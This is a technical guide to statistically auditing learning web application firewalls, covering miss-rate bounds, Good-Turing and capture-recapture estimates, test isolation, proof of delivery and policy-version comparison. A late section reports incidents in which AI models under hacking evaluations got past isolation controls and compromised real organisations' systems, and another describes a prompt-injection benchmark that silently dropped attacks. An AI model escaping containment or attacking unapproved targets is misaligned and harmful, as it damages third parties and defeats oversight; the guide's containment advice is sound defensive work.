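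*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes the adjustment. The tester records how often each class of scenario occurs in the test, models how often it occurs in real use, and weights the results accordingly. This works fairly well when the real mix is stable, but attackers can change the mix. Someone who discovers the WAF's gap in detecting database attacks will send every later attack through it, and the WAF will miss them all. The weighted figure is therefore useful for estimating exposure to routine, automated attacks, but much less useful for estimating exposure to a determined attacker.

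### When 400 scenarios count as fewer

The number in the formula is the number of valid, independent scenarios, and some scenarios in a test can be invalid or depend on others. If only 120 of the 400 attacks would have worked, the upper limit after a test with no misses rises from 0.75% to 2.5%.

Dependence between attacks can weaken the results more. Suppose the 400 attacks are variants of ten templates, 40 from each, and the WAF always treats the variants of a template alike. The auditor has then effectively run ten tests, and the upper limit is 26%, even though the results file still lists 400 different requests.

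Partial dependence is probably more common. Survey statisticians roughly correct for it by dividing the number of scenarios by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 40 variants and a correlation of only 0.1, the 400 attacks give about as much information as 82 independent ones, and the upper limit becomes 3.6%. The auditor can't measure the correlation from a clean test, because every result is the same, and has to estimate it from earlier tests in which some attacks got through.

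*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) collects reasons why software failures cluster. Inputs that cause failure often lie close together, so a run of similar inputs can cause several failures in a row. A failure can also corrupt the software's internal state and make the next one more likely. A firewall's successes can cluster too. If the WAF blocks the auditor's address after the first attack, the next 399 blocks carry no information about its ability to recognise attacks.

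Their mathematics allows for an assessor who is unsure whether the tests are independent. Assuming independence can make a claim much too optimistic, although in some cases it does no harm. They also found cases where a run with no failures gives less confidence than a run with a few. This can happen when failures might cluster, because a perfect record could mean either that the system is reliable or that the test never entered the region where it fails. A few scattered failures make the second explanation less likely.

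The shop should draw scenarios from many templates and report the number of templates beside the number of scenarios. If the two sets cost the same, 100 scenarios drawn from 100 templates are better evidence than 400 drawn from ten.

### Planting gaps in a copy

The limits given so far bound how often attacks get through, but they don't show how many gaps the test missed. Auditors can estimate this by creating some gaps on purpose and counting how many the test finds. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes injecting vulnerabilities into ordinary software to measure the rate at which security testers find them.

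For a WAF, a colleague makes an isolated copy of the policy and weakens it in, say, 20 places, by widening allowlist entries and adding exceptions. The colleague keeps the list of changes from the auditor, who runs the normal test against the copy. Suppose the test finds 15 of the 20 planted gaps and six that were already there. If it finds existing gaps at the same 75% rate, there are about 6 / 0.75 = 8 of them, and the test has missed about two.

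With only 20 planted gaps, this estimate is loose. A result of 15 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 51% to 91%, which puts the number of natural gaps between 7 and 12.

The larger uncertainty is whether planted gaps are as hard to find as natural ones. People tend to plant gaps they can easily think of, and switching off a whole rule makes a far wider gap than a learning system is likely to produce overnight. The test then finds nearly all the planted gaps, which makes people too confident that it would find the natural ones. If there are records of how the policy went wrong before, the auditor can make the test more realistic by recreating those gaps at their original width.

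Planting gaps is also the most direct way to check for places the scenario generator never reaches. If the test finds none of five gaps planted behind the login page, the generator probably never gets past that page, and the auditor can fix that before the real test. This check only covers places where someone thought to plant a gap.

### Comparing two generators

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging and releasing them, and later catching a second sample. If a quarter of the second catch has tags, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the population. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) writes this capture–recapture method as *n*₁/*N* ≈ *n*₁₂/*n*₂, where *N* is the size of the population, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two catches, and *n*₁₂ is the number of fish in both.

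An auditor can estimate the total number of gaps from the overlap between two scenario generators' findings. If one generator finds eight gaps and the other six, with four in common, the estimate is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12 gaps. Together they found ten different gaps, so about two remain undetected.

The formula assumes that every gap is equally easy to find and that the two generators find gaps independently. Wide gaps break the first assumption because they are easier to find than narrow ones, which makes the estimate too low. If a WAF has 20 gaps, eight so wide that any generator finds them and 12 too narrow for either to find, both generators report the same eight. The formula then gives 8 × 8 / 8 = 8, and the auditor wrongly concludes that no gaps are left to find. Generators that specialise in different kinds of attack rarely find the same gap, which makes the estimate too high. If they have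 no gaps in common, the formula divides by zero.

*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) uses a more flexible version to decide when a company has received enough bug reports from a crowd of outside testers. It allows for some bugs being harder to find and some testers being better than others. In its worked example, six batches of reports contained 12 different bugs, seven of which appeared in only one batch, and the method predicted 24 bugs in total. An auditor with several generators could treat each one's results as a batch. None of these methods can account for gaps that no generator can reach.

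A more basic problem is deciding whether two generators have found the same gap. In the example with eight gaps, six gaps and four matches, suppose two of the matches turn out to be different weaknesses on the same page. The overlap falls to two, and the estimate doubles to 24. Böhme notes that ecologists have this difficulty too. When researchers asked taxonomic experts whether two images showed the same species of bumblebee, the experts were right only 60% of the time.

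*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that capture–recapture does not work for fuzzing at all, because of both the identity and independence problems. It concludes that a fuzzing campaign gives little or no evidence about the vulnerabilities that remain. That conclusion seems too strong for a WAF audit with well-separated generators and carefully grouped results. Still, a low estimate from this method is weak evidence that few vulnerabilities remain, while a high one is a good reason to keep testing.

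### Good–Turing estimates

Böhme asks how likely the next test is to show something new, rather than asking the broader question of how many faults remain. His paper treats testing as a survey of species. Each test input is an animal, each distinct behaviour of the program is a species, and the test generator is the ecologist's method of catching animals. Ecologists have long had to estimate what their surveys missed, so testers can use their statistical methods.

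The main method is the Good–Turing estimate. It estimates the chance that the next attack will reveal a new kind of gap by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of attacks. If four kinds each appeared once in the shop's 400 attacks, that chance is about 4/400, or 1%.

To see why this works, imagine removing one of the 400 tests at random. There is a 4/400 chance that it showed a kind that none of the other 399 did. The 401st test relates to the first 400 in nearly the same way, so its chance of showing a new kind is about the same.

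Suppose the test found seven kinds of gap. Four appeared once, two appeared twice and one appeared 12 times, so the WAF admitted 20 of the 400 attacks, a miss rate of 5%. The Good–Turing figure implies that even if the shop closed all seven gaps completely, the WAF would still admit about 1% of this generator's attacks.

A related formula, which Böhme takes from the ecologist Anne Chao, estimates how many kinds there are in total. It adds roughly *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the number already found, where *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen once and *f*₂ the number seen twice. Here it adds 16/4 = 4, for a total of 11. Böhme advises treating the result as a lower bound, because some species live only in places the survey never visited.

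Böhme's own example applies the method on a much larger scale. He ran a fuzzer on an image-processing library and counted the different paths its inputs took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 447 paths exactly once, which gives an estimated chance of about seven in a million that the next input would take a new path. After a day, the number of such paths had dropped to 95 and the estimated chance to eight in ten million. The program had not crashed, and any remaining fault would have to involve a new path or behaviour, so Böhme could use the estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input would expose a fault.

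When a WAF blocks every attack, an auditor can still use that idea by recording which rule blocked each one. If 12 rules fired exactly once in 400 attacks, there is about a 3% chance that the next attack triggers something new, either another rule or a gap. This bound is looser than the 0.75% from the zero-failure calculation, but it shows that the generator is still producing new behaviour, so the test may be worth extending.

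#### How far to trust the estimate

Four hundred tests is a small sample for this method. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case squared error of the Good–Turing estimate at a little over 0.6/*n*, or a typical error of about 3.9 percentage points for 400 tests. The worst case occurs when a large share of the tests show kinds that appear only once. With four such kinds, the typical error is about half a point to a point, which is still large relative to the 1% estimate. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) offers an estimator with less systematic error, but with 400 tests, random error is the bigger problem.

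If no kind appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, which no finite test can justify. In that case, Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, replace the count of zero with one, which would give the shop an estimate of 1/400, or 0.25%.

Their paper also corrects an overestimate that occurs when one test reveals several new things at once, because the ordinary estimate counts each of them. In their example, the 100th run of a program enters a part of the code that no earlier run had visited, and the number of code elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. They instead count the tests that contain at least one element seen only once. There were three, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this change cut the typical error to about a fifth. The change matters for a WAF when a scenario has several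 steps. If the shop's four new kinds of gap came from two scenarios, each of which involved logging in, uploading a file and opening it, the better estimate is 2/400, or 0.5%.

Like capture–recapture, the method also depends on how the auditor groups results. The estimate will be high if the auditor gives every admitted request its own kind, and low if they put all the requests in a single kind. Like every figure here, the estimate covers only what the generator can produce.

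### Searching for failures or sampling them

A generator can also use the WAF's responses to choose what to try next, which the one described so far does not do. For example, it can produce more scenarios like those the WAF nearly admitted. Fuzzers commonly use feedback this way in a method called greybox fuzzing, keeping any input that reaches new code and generating further inputs from it.

Searching is usually better than random sampling for finding a narrow gap. If a gap lets through 0.01% of attacks, random sampling needs about 30,000 attacks for a 95% chance of finding it. A search guided by feedback on how close each attack comes to the gap may need a few hundred. Real attackers can also learn from a firewall's responses, so a gap that is easy to find by searching is serious even if random tests rarely hit it.

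When a search concentrates on some kinds of attack, the share of attacks admitted no longer measures the miss rate. Suppose a search sends 400 attacks and 60 get through. The 15% figure describes how well the search did. To recover a miss rate, the auditor has to reweight the results to match an ordinary sample. Say the search sent 200 attacks to the file-upload page, where all 60 misses occurred, and 200 elsewhere. An ordinary sample would have sent only 2% of its attacks to that page. The reweighted miss rate is 2% of 60/200 plus 98% of 0/200, or 0.6%. This is a simple case of the Horvitz–Thompson method. With no misses in 200 attacks, the rate elsewhere could still be as high as 1.5%, so the true overall rate could be around 2%.

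Reweighting requires the auditor to know how likely the search was to choose each kind of attack and how likely the ordinary sample was to include it. If a language model picks each new attack after reading the previous results, nobody knows those probabilities. Reweighting also can't correct for kinds of attack that the search never tried.

Search also makes estimates of what remains undiscovered less reliable. Good–Turing assumes that the chance of finding each kind stays constant during the test, but a search is designed to raise it. In 2018, Böhme reported that the estimates still held up fairly well for a popular greybox fuzzer, because the effect fades as a long campaign runs out of discoveries. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the ordinary estimators substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers. An engineer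 who stopped when the estimate looked low enough might have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer. Corrected estimators exist, and Lee and Böhme improved one of them, but the tests used software fuzzers, not firewalls. A few hundred attacks is also far too few for the effect to fade by itself.

A scenario generator that is rewarded simply for causing failures can also get stuck on one narrow family of easy ones, or exploit loopholes in the simulator that have no meaning on the road. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes these problems in generating difficult scenarios for self-driving cars. It points out that two crashes with different causes can earn the same reward, as when one car notices an obstacle late and another notices it but doesn't brake. The paper's system diagnoses each failure first and uses the diagnosis to choose the next scenario.

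These arguments come from another field, but they have equivalents for a WAF. A search that scores a point for every admitted attack will find one gap and send 300 variants through it. If nobody checks validity during the search, it can also score points with attacks that don't work. The auditor can reduce both problems by giving credit only for the first working attack through each gap, and by limiting how many scenarios the search may use on any one page or family.

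Sampling is useful because somebody usually has to make a decision based on the result. The shop's sheet sets tolerated miss rates, and only a sample with known probabilities can show whether the WAF meets them. A clean sample also has a definite meaning, whereas a search that finds nothing may mean that the WAF is good or that the search was poor, and no formula can tell which. But a sample big enough to find narrow gaps may be impractical, and a search can produce a list of specific weaknesses, which is more useful than a percentage to whoever has to fix the policy.

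Dividing the sample into families doesn't remove the need for a search. Böhme reviews studies, starting with Duran and Ntafos in the 1980s, that compared picking test inputs from every category with picking them purely at random. Most found that the two methods reveal similar numbers of faults, although later theoretical work identified conditions in which categories help more. The shop uses ten families to get a separate result for each.

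An audit with enough money should sample attacks to measure the miss rate, search for more gaps to add to the list, and keep the two sets of results separate. If the search finds a gap that none of the 400 sampled attacks hit, the results are still compatible. The sample showed only that its generator probably produces attacks that hit that gap less than 0.75% of the time, but an attacker who knows about the gap can get through it every time.

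## Running the test on a system that learns

Sending 800 test requests to a WAF takes little time. The documentation for *Go-FTW*, a WAF-testing tool from the developers of the OWASP Core Rule Set, shows a run of 2,354 tests that finished in 19 seconds. Most of the auditor's work goes into making sure that the requests reach the WAF and that the WAF doesn't learn from them. The auditor first records the policy version, then chooses where to test, proves that scenarios reach the WAF, sends attacks mixed with legitimate requests, logs each decision, and restores the system afterwards.

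### Recording the policy version

Before sending anything, the auditor saves the policy version and, on a firewall that learns, the learned data too. Citrix's NetScaler firewall keeps this data in separate database files. Citrix's *Best Practise for NetScaler Application Firewall Learning Mode* recommends backing up those files, since an administrator can load them on another device.

Those files can contain changes that haven't taken effect yet. Citrix's *Dynamic profiling* describes a mode in which the firewall collects examples of some traffic up to a set threshold, alerts an administrator, and automatically adds an exception unless someone objects within a grace period. A policy the auditor saved in the morning may therefore be out of date by the afternoon, even if no new traffic has arrived.

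The record should also include the settings that determine what happens after the WAF detects an attack. F5's WAF, for example, has a "transparent" mode that lets traffic through even when it violates the policy. With a cloud WAF, the customer usually can't copy the vendor's model, so the auditor records the time and the customer's settings and asks the vendor which model version was running.

The auditor can check whether the saved files still match the ones in use by comparing their hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the files. If a hash changes during the test, the results come from two policy versions, and the auditor should separate the results by time or restart the test.

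### A frozen copy, a shadow or the live system

A frozen copy is a duplicate of the WAF on an isolated network, with learning switched off and a test copy of the shop behind it. If the WAF misses an attack, the attack reaches only the test shop. The auditor can also reload the same policy version and repeat any scenario whose result looks odd.

Balarajah, Rossenhoevel and Monkman (2023), in *Benchmarking Methodology for Network Security Device Performance*, also require an isolated network. They wrote the method for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, mainly to compare how much traffic devices can handle. It isn't meant for devices that rely on machine learning, and an auditor who followed its instruction to disable such features would switch off what the audit is meant to test. The frozen copy has to keep using its learned model, and only the updates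 should stop.

A copy can differ from the live WAF in ways that matter. Someone may have added an exception to the live WAF last week, or the live WAF may lack the encryption key for one of the shop's addresses and be unable to read requests sent there. The copy also handles much less traffic. Balarajah and colleagues address some of these differences by sending legitimate unencrypted and encrypted web traffic, each at 45% of the device's maximum rate for that type. At the same time, they send about ten attacks per second, some encrypted and some not.

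They also require testers to turn off "fail-open" behaviour, in which a device that fails lets traffic through uninspected. That is fair when comparing products, but for an audit the copy should have the same setting as production, because a WAF that stops inspecting traffic under heavy load has a gap that testing under light load won't reveal.

A shadow deployment is a second WAF that receives a copy of production traffic and makes decisions that nothing enforces. The auditor adds scenarios to the copied stream, so they never reach the real shop. This lets the auditor test a policy while it is still adapting, with a realistic traffic mix and load. But if the shadow would have blocked a login, it still receives the customer's later requests, which would not arrive if its decision were enforced. The test also misses any exception that applies before the traffic is copied. And if the shadow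 learns from the test and the shop later puts its policy into production, that policy will include what it learned from the test traffic.

Only a live test covers the exceptions, load and encrypted paths that real attackers meet. It is also the riskiest option, because a missed attack reaches the real shop, the test may slow the site or block customers who share the tester's address, and the live policy may learn from the test traffic. Karakoc and Yilmaz avoided the worst of these risks with commercial WAFs by putting dummy pages behind them. The shop could do the same, but an allowlist learned for its checkout page won't apply to a dummy page, so the test would cover only the signatures and models that all pages share.

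The shop's best plan is probably to send all 800 scenarios to a frozen copy, then send a small sample to the live WAF, with the attacks altered to be harmless if they succeed. Forty live attacks are too few to measure a miss rate, but they can show whether the copy behaves enough like the live WAF to stand in for it. If the live WAF admits an attack that the copy blocks, the auditor should first look for an exception or a path that the copy lacks.

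### Keeping the test out of the training data

A test can contaminate what the WAF learns in two ways. First, the WAF can learn the attacks as normal traffic. If it trains on the requests it allowed, the attacks it missed enter the training data and reinforce the gaps the test just found. In WAPP's poisoning experiment, about five planted records were enough to break an unguarded rule, and the shop's test sends 40 attacks per family.

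The tester's address can make this worse, because F5's WAF learns much faster from trusted addresses and the shop's office network may well be on the trusted list. F5 warns that administrators should trust all addresses only in a test environment where every client is legitimate. If they do so elsewhere, the software treats every violation as a false positive and disables the check that caught it.

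In the other direction, the WAF may learn to associate attacks with the auditor's address, testing tool or timing, and block on that basis. It then does well in the next audit but is no better at stopping attacks from anyone else.

A WAF can start blocking a tester even without retraining. In *How could I exclude Vulnerability scanners from Session Tracking?*, a post on F5's user forum, an administrator describes a WAF that quickly blocked the company's own vulnerability scanner, which made the scan's results invalid. Exempting the scanner's address from blocking didn't fix this, because the WAF then gave no protection against the scanner's requests and the results overstated what would normally get through.

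#### Choosing the right exclusion

F5's *Managing IP Address Exceptions* names penetration tools and scanners among the typical uses of special settings for an address. According to F5's *Add IP Address Exceptions*, several such settings exist, and most of them would spoil an audit:

- "Never block" admits every request, so every attack counts as a miss.
- "Exclude IP address from policy builder traffic" sounds right, but it tells the learning software to trust everything from that address.
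- The logging exclusion removes the auditor's evidence.
- "Exclude IP address from learning suggestions" is the one to use, since it affects what the WAF learns and not what it blocks.

An exclusion can also fail. In 2020, F5 recorded a fault in two versions of BIG-IQ, its central management product, that caused the learning software to learn from excluded addresses as it did from any others.

The auditor can test the exclusion on a copy of the WAF with learning switched on. The auditor repeats a harmless request with an invented form field from an ordinary address until the WAF suggests adding the field to the policy. Then the auditor does the same from the excluded address with a different invented field. If the WAF suggests adding that field too, the exclusion doesn't work.

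#### Avoiding recognition

Any label that identifies test traffic to the learning software, such as a special header or address range, could also influence the WAF's decisions. Balarajah and colleagues list a block of addresses reserved for testing, which limits the damage if someone accidentally connects a test network to the internet. But customers never send requests from those addresses, so a model that takes addresses into account may treat test requests differently. On a properly isolated copy, the auditor can imitate ordinary customer addresses.

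For a WAF that retrains nightly, the safest method is to keep the list of test requests outside the WAF and delete the matching training records before the next retraining. This requires the vendor to give access to those records, and it won't work if the model updates every few minutes. However often the model updates, the auditor should repeat a few scenarios from a new address with a different tool. If the decisions change, the WAF is probably responding to the tester rather than the attack.

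### Attacks that never arrived

A successful attack is good evidence that it got through, but a failed one is weak evidence that the firewall stopped it. *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents repair vulnerable software, calls offensive success "self-certifying" but says defensive success is not. To the sender, a block may look like silence or an error message, but so may a dropped packet, an expired login or a crashed test server. *GreyZone* (2026), which covers attacks on AI agents, likewise says that a delivery failure or timeout doesn't by itself show that the target resisted.

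Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, found an extreme case in a benchmark for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent will read. The test program inserted the attack only if a free-text field in the scenario matched one of four phrases. Otherwise it omitted the attack without an error or warning. As a result, 39 of the 43 attack payloads never reached the agent, yet the program ran every scenario and counted each one as an attack trial.

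Despite the missing attacks, that benchmark reported an attack success rate of 62.8% for one model. The program also counted an attack as successful if the agent used a tool that the attacker wanted it to use, even when the user's own task required that tool. In Shaw's corrected test, the same model read the injected text in 41 of 43 scenarios and never followed it, so its rate was 0%. Shaw doesn't conclude that the model is safe, because nobody had adapted the attacks to it.

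One independent researcher did the audit and didn't name the benchmark, so outsiders can't easily check the count. But the fault is an ordinary one, and in a firewall test it would create false assurance. Suppose a router in front of the shop's WAF drops 39 of 43 attacks and the WAF blocks the other four. A program that counts every failed attack as a block would report 43 out of 43. The 95% upper limit on the WAF's miss rate would then appear to be 6.7%, when it should be 53% because only four attacks reached the WAF.

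A large results file can come from only a few distinct tests. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) re-examined a security test of AI agents with 10,200 rows of results and found that they came from 180 requests to a model and 15 distinct inputs. It recommends recording an attack's delivery separately from its effect.

### Proving delivery

Before testing the WAF, the auditor should test the network without it, or with the WAF set only to forward traffic. Balarajah and colleagues require this reference test and recommend recording how many packets the test network loses. The auditor can then use three controls to tell a real block from a failed delivery.

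The first is a receiver that sits behind the WAF and records every request that gets through. OWASP CRS's *Testing the Rule Set* describes a test bench that uses a small web server called Albedo as the receiver. The receiver should keep the whole request, because some firewalls remove the harmful part and pass on the rest. If a request arrives altered, the auditor sends the altered version to the test shop to see whether it still does harm.

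A second control is to run all the scenarios with the WAF's blocking off. The Core Rule Set's test bench does this with a detection-only setting, which logs attacks but lets them through. Every scenario should then reach the receiver, and any that doesn't has a delivery problem. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) makes a similar comparison for the protections around AI coding agents. It runs the same attack with a protection on and off, usually ten times each way because the agents' behaviour varies. If a WAF learns from the traffic it admits, the blocking-off run is the most dangerous part of the test because it admits all 400 attacks, so it should be done on a copy with learning off.

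This run can also expose faults in the scoring. Shaw noticed that the faulty benchmark reported many wrongful refusals even for an agent with no defence, which could not have refused anything. If the shop's results show blocks while blocking is off, either some other device is stopping the traffic or the scoring is wrong.

The last control is legitimate traffic that must pass. If a request that the WAF normally admits does not reach the receiver, the auditor stops and finds out why before counting any more blocks.

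Combining the receiver's records with the WAF's log gives four outcomes for an attack:

| Arrives with blocking off | Arrives with blocking on | WAF's log with blocking on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Shows a block | Blocked |
| Yes | Yes, still harmful | Any | Missed |
| Yes | No | Shows no block | Unscored |
| No | No | Any | Not delivered |

*Agentic Security* (2026), a review of tools that use language models for penetration testing, found that when most testing programs can't evaluate an attempt, they silently record it as a failed attack. The paper confirmed this in its own evaluation of PyRIT, an open-source tool for attacking AI systems. If *u* is the share of successful attacks that the program can't score, the reported success rate is the true rate multiplied by 1 − *u*.

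The lost results tend to come from the most serious attacks. Suppose the shop's WAF admits 40 of 400 attacks, and 20 of those make the test shop hang. If the program records the timeouts as blocks, the miss rate appears to be 5% instead of 10%, and the count leaves out the 20 attacks that did the most damage.

The auditor should therefore report unscored attempts separately and give a range for the miss rate. If the WAF blocks 350 attacks and misses 20, and 30 remain unscored, the miss rate among scored attacks is 20/370, or 5.4%. The rate for all 400 could be anywhere from 5% to 12.5%, depending on how many of the unscored 30 the WAF missed.

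### Sending the scenarios and logging decisions

The auditor mixes the 400 attacks with the 400 legitimate scenarios in random order, because an unbroken run of attacks would make it easy for the WAF to block the sender. The auditor also starts a new session for each scenario unless the scenario needs an earlier one. Balarajah and colleagues run the legitimate traffic by itself first and send attacks only after it passes. Once the attacks start, fewer than 0.01% of the legitimate transactions may fail, and the device must not mistake any of them for an attack.

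After every ten attacks or so, the auditor uses the same address to send one of a few simple requests that the WAF is known to admit. The shop's legitimate scenarios can't serve as this check because they test what the WAF wrongly blocks. If a check fails, the WAF may have started blocking the address, and the blocks since the last successful check don't count towards the miss rate. Blocking a hostile address is still useful protection and is worth reporting, but an attacker can move to another address.

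For each scenario, the log should contain its identifier, the time, the policy version, what the receiver got, the WAF's decision, and the rule or score behind that decision. Go-FTW can send requests faster than the web server writes its log, so an entry may not exist yet when the tool looks for it. The tool therefore sends a separate request before and after each test to write a marker in the log, and repeats the second request until its marker appears. Because the markers show where each test's entries begin and end, the test request itself needs no label. Marker requests must also stay out of the training data.

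When the auditor can't read a cloud WAF's log, Go-FTW can use the response's status code instead, such as 403 for "forbidden". The code is weaker evidence because the shop's own software may return it when a customer requests a page she isn't allowed to see. A receiver behind the WAF shows whether the request got through, as it must have if the shop refused it.

A testing tool's summary line can also mislead. One example in Go-FTW's documentation ends with "All tests successful!" after running six tests and skipping 3,322. The message is accurate because the user had asked for only those six, but someone who reads only the last line would not know that the other tests were skipped. The tool can also force chosen tests to pass. An audit report should list every skipped test and forced result, with the reason for each.

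### Restoring the system

The Core Rule Set's testing guide tells users to back up their configuration before testing and undo the test settings afterward. If an auditor forgets to turn blocking back on, the audit itself causes a silent policy failure, because the WAF logs attacks without stopping them.

After testing a learning WAF, the auditor has to restore both the policy and the learned data, because the test can leave effects in either one. According to NetScaler's documentation, skipping a learned rule only removes it from the learning database, so the firewall may learn it again. Deploying a learned rule also removes it from the database, but adds an exception to the policy.

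Restoring a saved state is simple on a copy, but on the live WAF it also discards whatever the WAF learned from real customers during the test. If the vendor supports it, the auditor can avoid that loss by deleting only the test records and retraining. Afterwards, the auditor compares the hashes again where the policy should be unchanged and resends a few attacks the WAF blocked before the test.

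### When an AI agent generates the attacks

Any test with working attacks needs written permission from the systems' owner, and often from the hosting company and the WAF vendor, whose equipment carries the traffic. The permission should name the permitted targets, the hours, and the people who can stop the test. Unlike a conventional generator, which sends what its operator tells it to, an AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal and may choose a target that nobody approved.

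In July 2026, two AI companies disclosed that models being tested for hacking ability had reached the systems of real organisations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that got past the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), models in six of those runs had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it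 open. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

In a WAF audit, the simplest way to contain the agent is to give it no network connection it could use for an attack. The agent writes scenarios to a file, and an ordinary program sends them to a fixed list of permitted addresses. The program can write the WAF's decisions back to the file so the agent can use them to choose its next attack.

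If the agent has to interact with the target directly, it should do so on an isolated network that contains only test copies. Anthropic says checking every path to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal its problem sooner. It also thinks clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. The shop should give its agent such instructions, but the network has to enforce them too, because an agent can misread its situation or ignore its instructions.

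The shop should also set a stopping rule before the test, so that nobody has to judge an alert under pressure. For example, any attempt to contact an address outside the permitted list could automatically halt the run until someone explains the attempt. Some of these halts will be false alarms, but on a frozen copy the auditor can reload the same policy version and rerun the test.

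## Comparing policy versions to tell drift from an old gap

A test of the current policy can show that the WAF admits an attack, but not how long it has done so. To find out, the auditor loads an earlier policy version into the frozen copy and sends the same scenarios again. If the earlier version blocks an attack that the current one admits, policy drift opened the gap. If both versions admit it, the gap is at least as old as the earlier version, and undoing the updates made since then won't close it.

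### One set of scenarios, two versions

Suppose the shop saves its policy every night, and the auditor compares today's version with the one from 30 nights ago. The old version blocks 372 of the 400 attacks, and today's version blocks 364.

| | New version blocks | New version admits |
|---|---|---|
| Old version blocks | 357 | 15 |
| Old version admits | 7 | 21 |

The new version misses 36 attacks. The old version also missed 21 of them, so those gaps are old. The other 15 misses are new. The updates also closed the gaps that had let seven other attacks through.

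A fair comparison keeps everything except the policy the same, including the test shop, the network and the order of the scenarios. To judge which version is better overall, the auditor also has to choose the scenarios without looking at either version's decisions. Suppose a search against the new version finds 60 attacks that get through, and the old version blocks 45 of them. Those 45 misses are new, but they don't show that the new version is worse overall, because a search against the old version might have found just as many attacks that only the new version blocks.

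With a cloud WAF, the customer usually can't reload the vendor's old model. The auditor can instead send the same scenarios every month and keep the results. However, a difference between months may come from a change in the test set-up.

Before comparing two versions, the auditor should send the scenarios to one version twice, because some systems give different answers to the same input. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, measured this at Amazon with a language model. When they reran the unchanged model on 25,282 questions, 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong, although its overall accuracy moved by only 0.02 percentage points. On different hardware or software, 2.4% to 2.8% of answers switched. At the 1.3% rate, about five of the shop's 400 results would change even if the policy hadn't. A WAF with fixed rules should repeat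 its decisions exactly, and if it doesn't, someone may have left learning on.

### Testing the total, then each family

The 357 attacks that both versions block and the 21 that both admit don't help to show which version is better. Only the 22 attacks with changed results do. If the two versions were equally good, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. Of the 4,194,304 ways that 22 coins can land, 280,600 have 15 or more heads. Doubling that to include 15 or more tails gives

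*p* = 2 × 280,600 / 4,194,304 ≈ 0.13.

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The *p*-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if neither version were better. Researchers usually look for a *p*-value below 0.05, so the total is weak evidence that the policy got worse.

Ignoring the pairing would make the evidence look weaker still. If the auditor treated 28 misses in 400 and 36 in 400 as results from two separate sets of attacks, the *p*-value would be about 0.3. Pairing matters more in an example from Kübler and colleagues, where a compressed version of their language model lost 0.79 points of accuracy. That loss was hard to tell from noise without pairing, but the paired test gave a *p*-value of about 0.00002.

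Most of the shop's newly admitted attacks belong to one family. Twelve of the 15 are stored scripts, and the new version blocks none of the stored scripts that the old version admitted, out of 40 in the family. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all 12 going the same way would be 2/4,096, or about 0.0005. With ten families, the auditor had ten chances to find a result like this, so a simple correction multiplies the *p*-value by ten, to 0.005, which is still strong evidence of a loss.

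Suppose the old version blocked 38 of the 40 stored scripts in one attack family and the new version blocks 26. The miss rate for that family has risen from 5% to 35%. Across the other nine families, the new version misses three attacks that the old one blocked, but blocks seven that the old one missed. The total for all ten families understates the severe loss in the first because it includes the small improvements in the others.

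Kübler and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations. Pooling all the results worked best when a model had become worse at many tasks, and a test based on the largest single drop worked best when it had become worse at only one. An audit needs both kinds of test, because a learning firewall can get worse in either way. The auditor also has to fix the families beforehand, as the shop's requirement sheet does. If the auditor defined a family to fit the misses after seeing them, multiplying by ten would be far too small a correction.

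A family of 40 is too small to show modest losses this way because, with none newly blocked, it takes nine newly admitted attacks to bring the corrected *p*-value below 0.05. The calculation also assumes that the scenarios are independent. If the 12 stored scripts were variants of two templates, they would provide closer to two independent observations than 12.

#### When one miss is enough

One of the other three newly admitted attacks is a harmful upload, which has the highest severity on the shop's sheet. If nothing else changed in that family, the family's *p*-value is 1, the weakest possible result. The shop should still act on the upload immediately, because the attack works, it reached the test shop, and the old version blocked it.

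McNemar's test helps the auditor generalise from the scenarios to other attacks that the generator could have produced. The auditor needs such a test to claim that the WAF has become worse at blocking uploads in general. To show that one particular attack gets through, the auditor only has to repeat it a few times on each version. If the new version lets it through three times in ten, that is still a gap, because an attacker can try again.

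#### Which scenarios to keep

Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping test questions whose results are unlikely to change between versions, because unchanged results don't show which version is better. In one set of 12,032 questions, they found 5,604 whose results never changed in ten slightly randomised runs. The remaining questions accounted for 86% to 89% of the changes that two compressed models caused.

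Dropping the attacks that every version has blocked for years is risky in a firewall audit, because failing to block one of those families would be among the worst things an update could cause. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, an update can reverse even correct decisions that the old model made with high confidence. A shorter test set is reasonable for a nightly check if it keeps several scenarios from every attack family and the full set still runs regularly.

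### Why the average can improve while a family is lost

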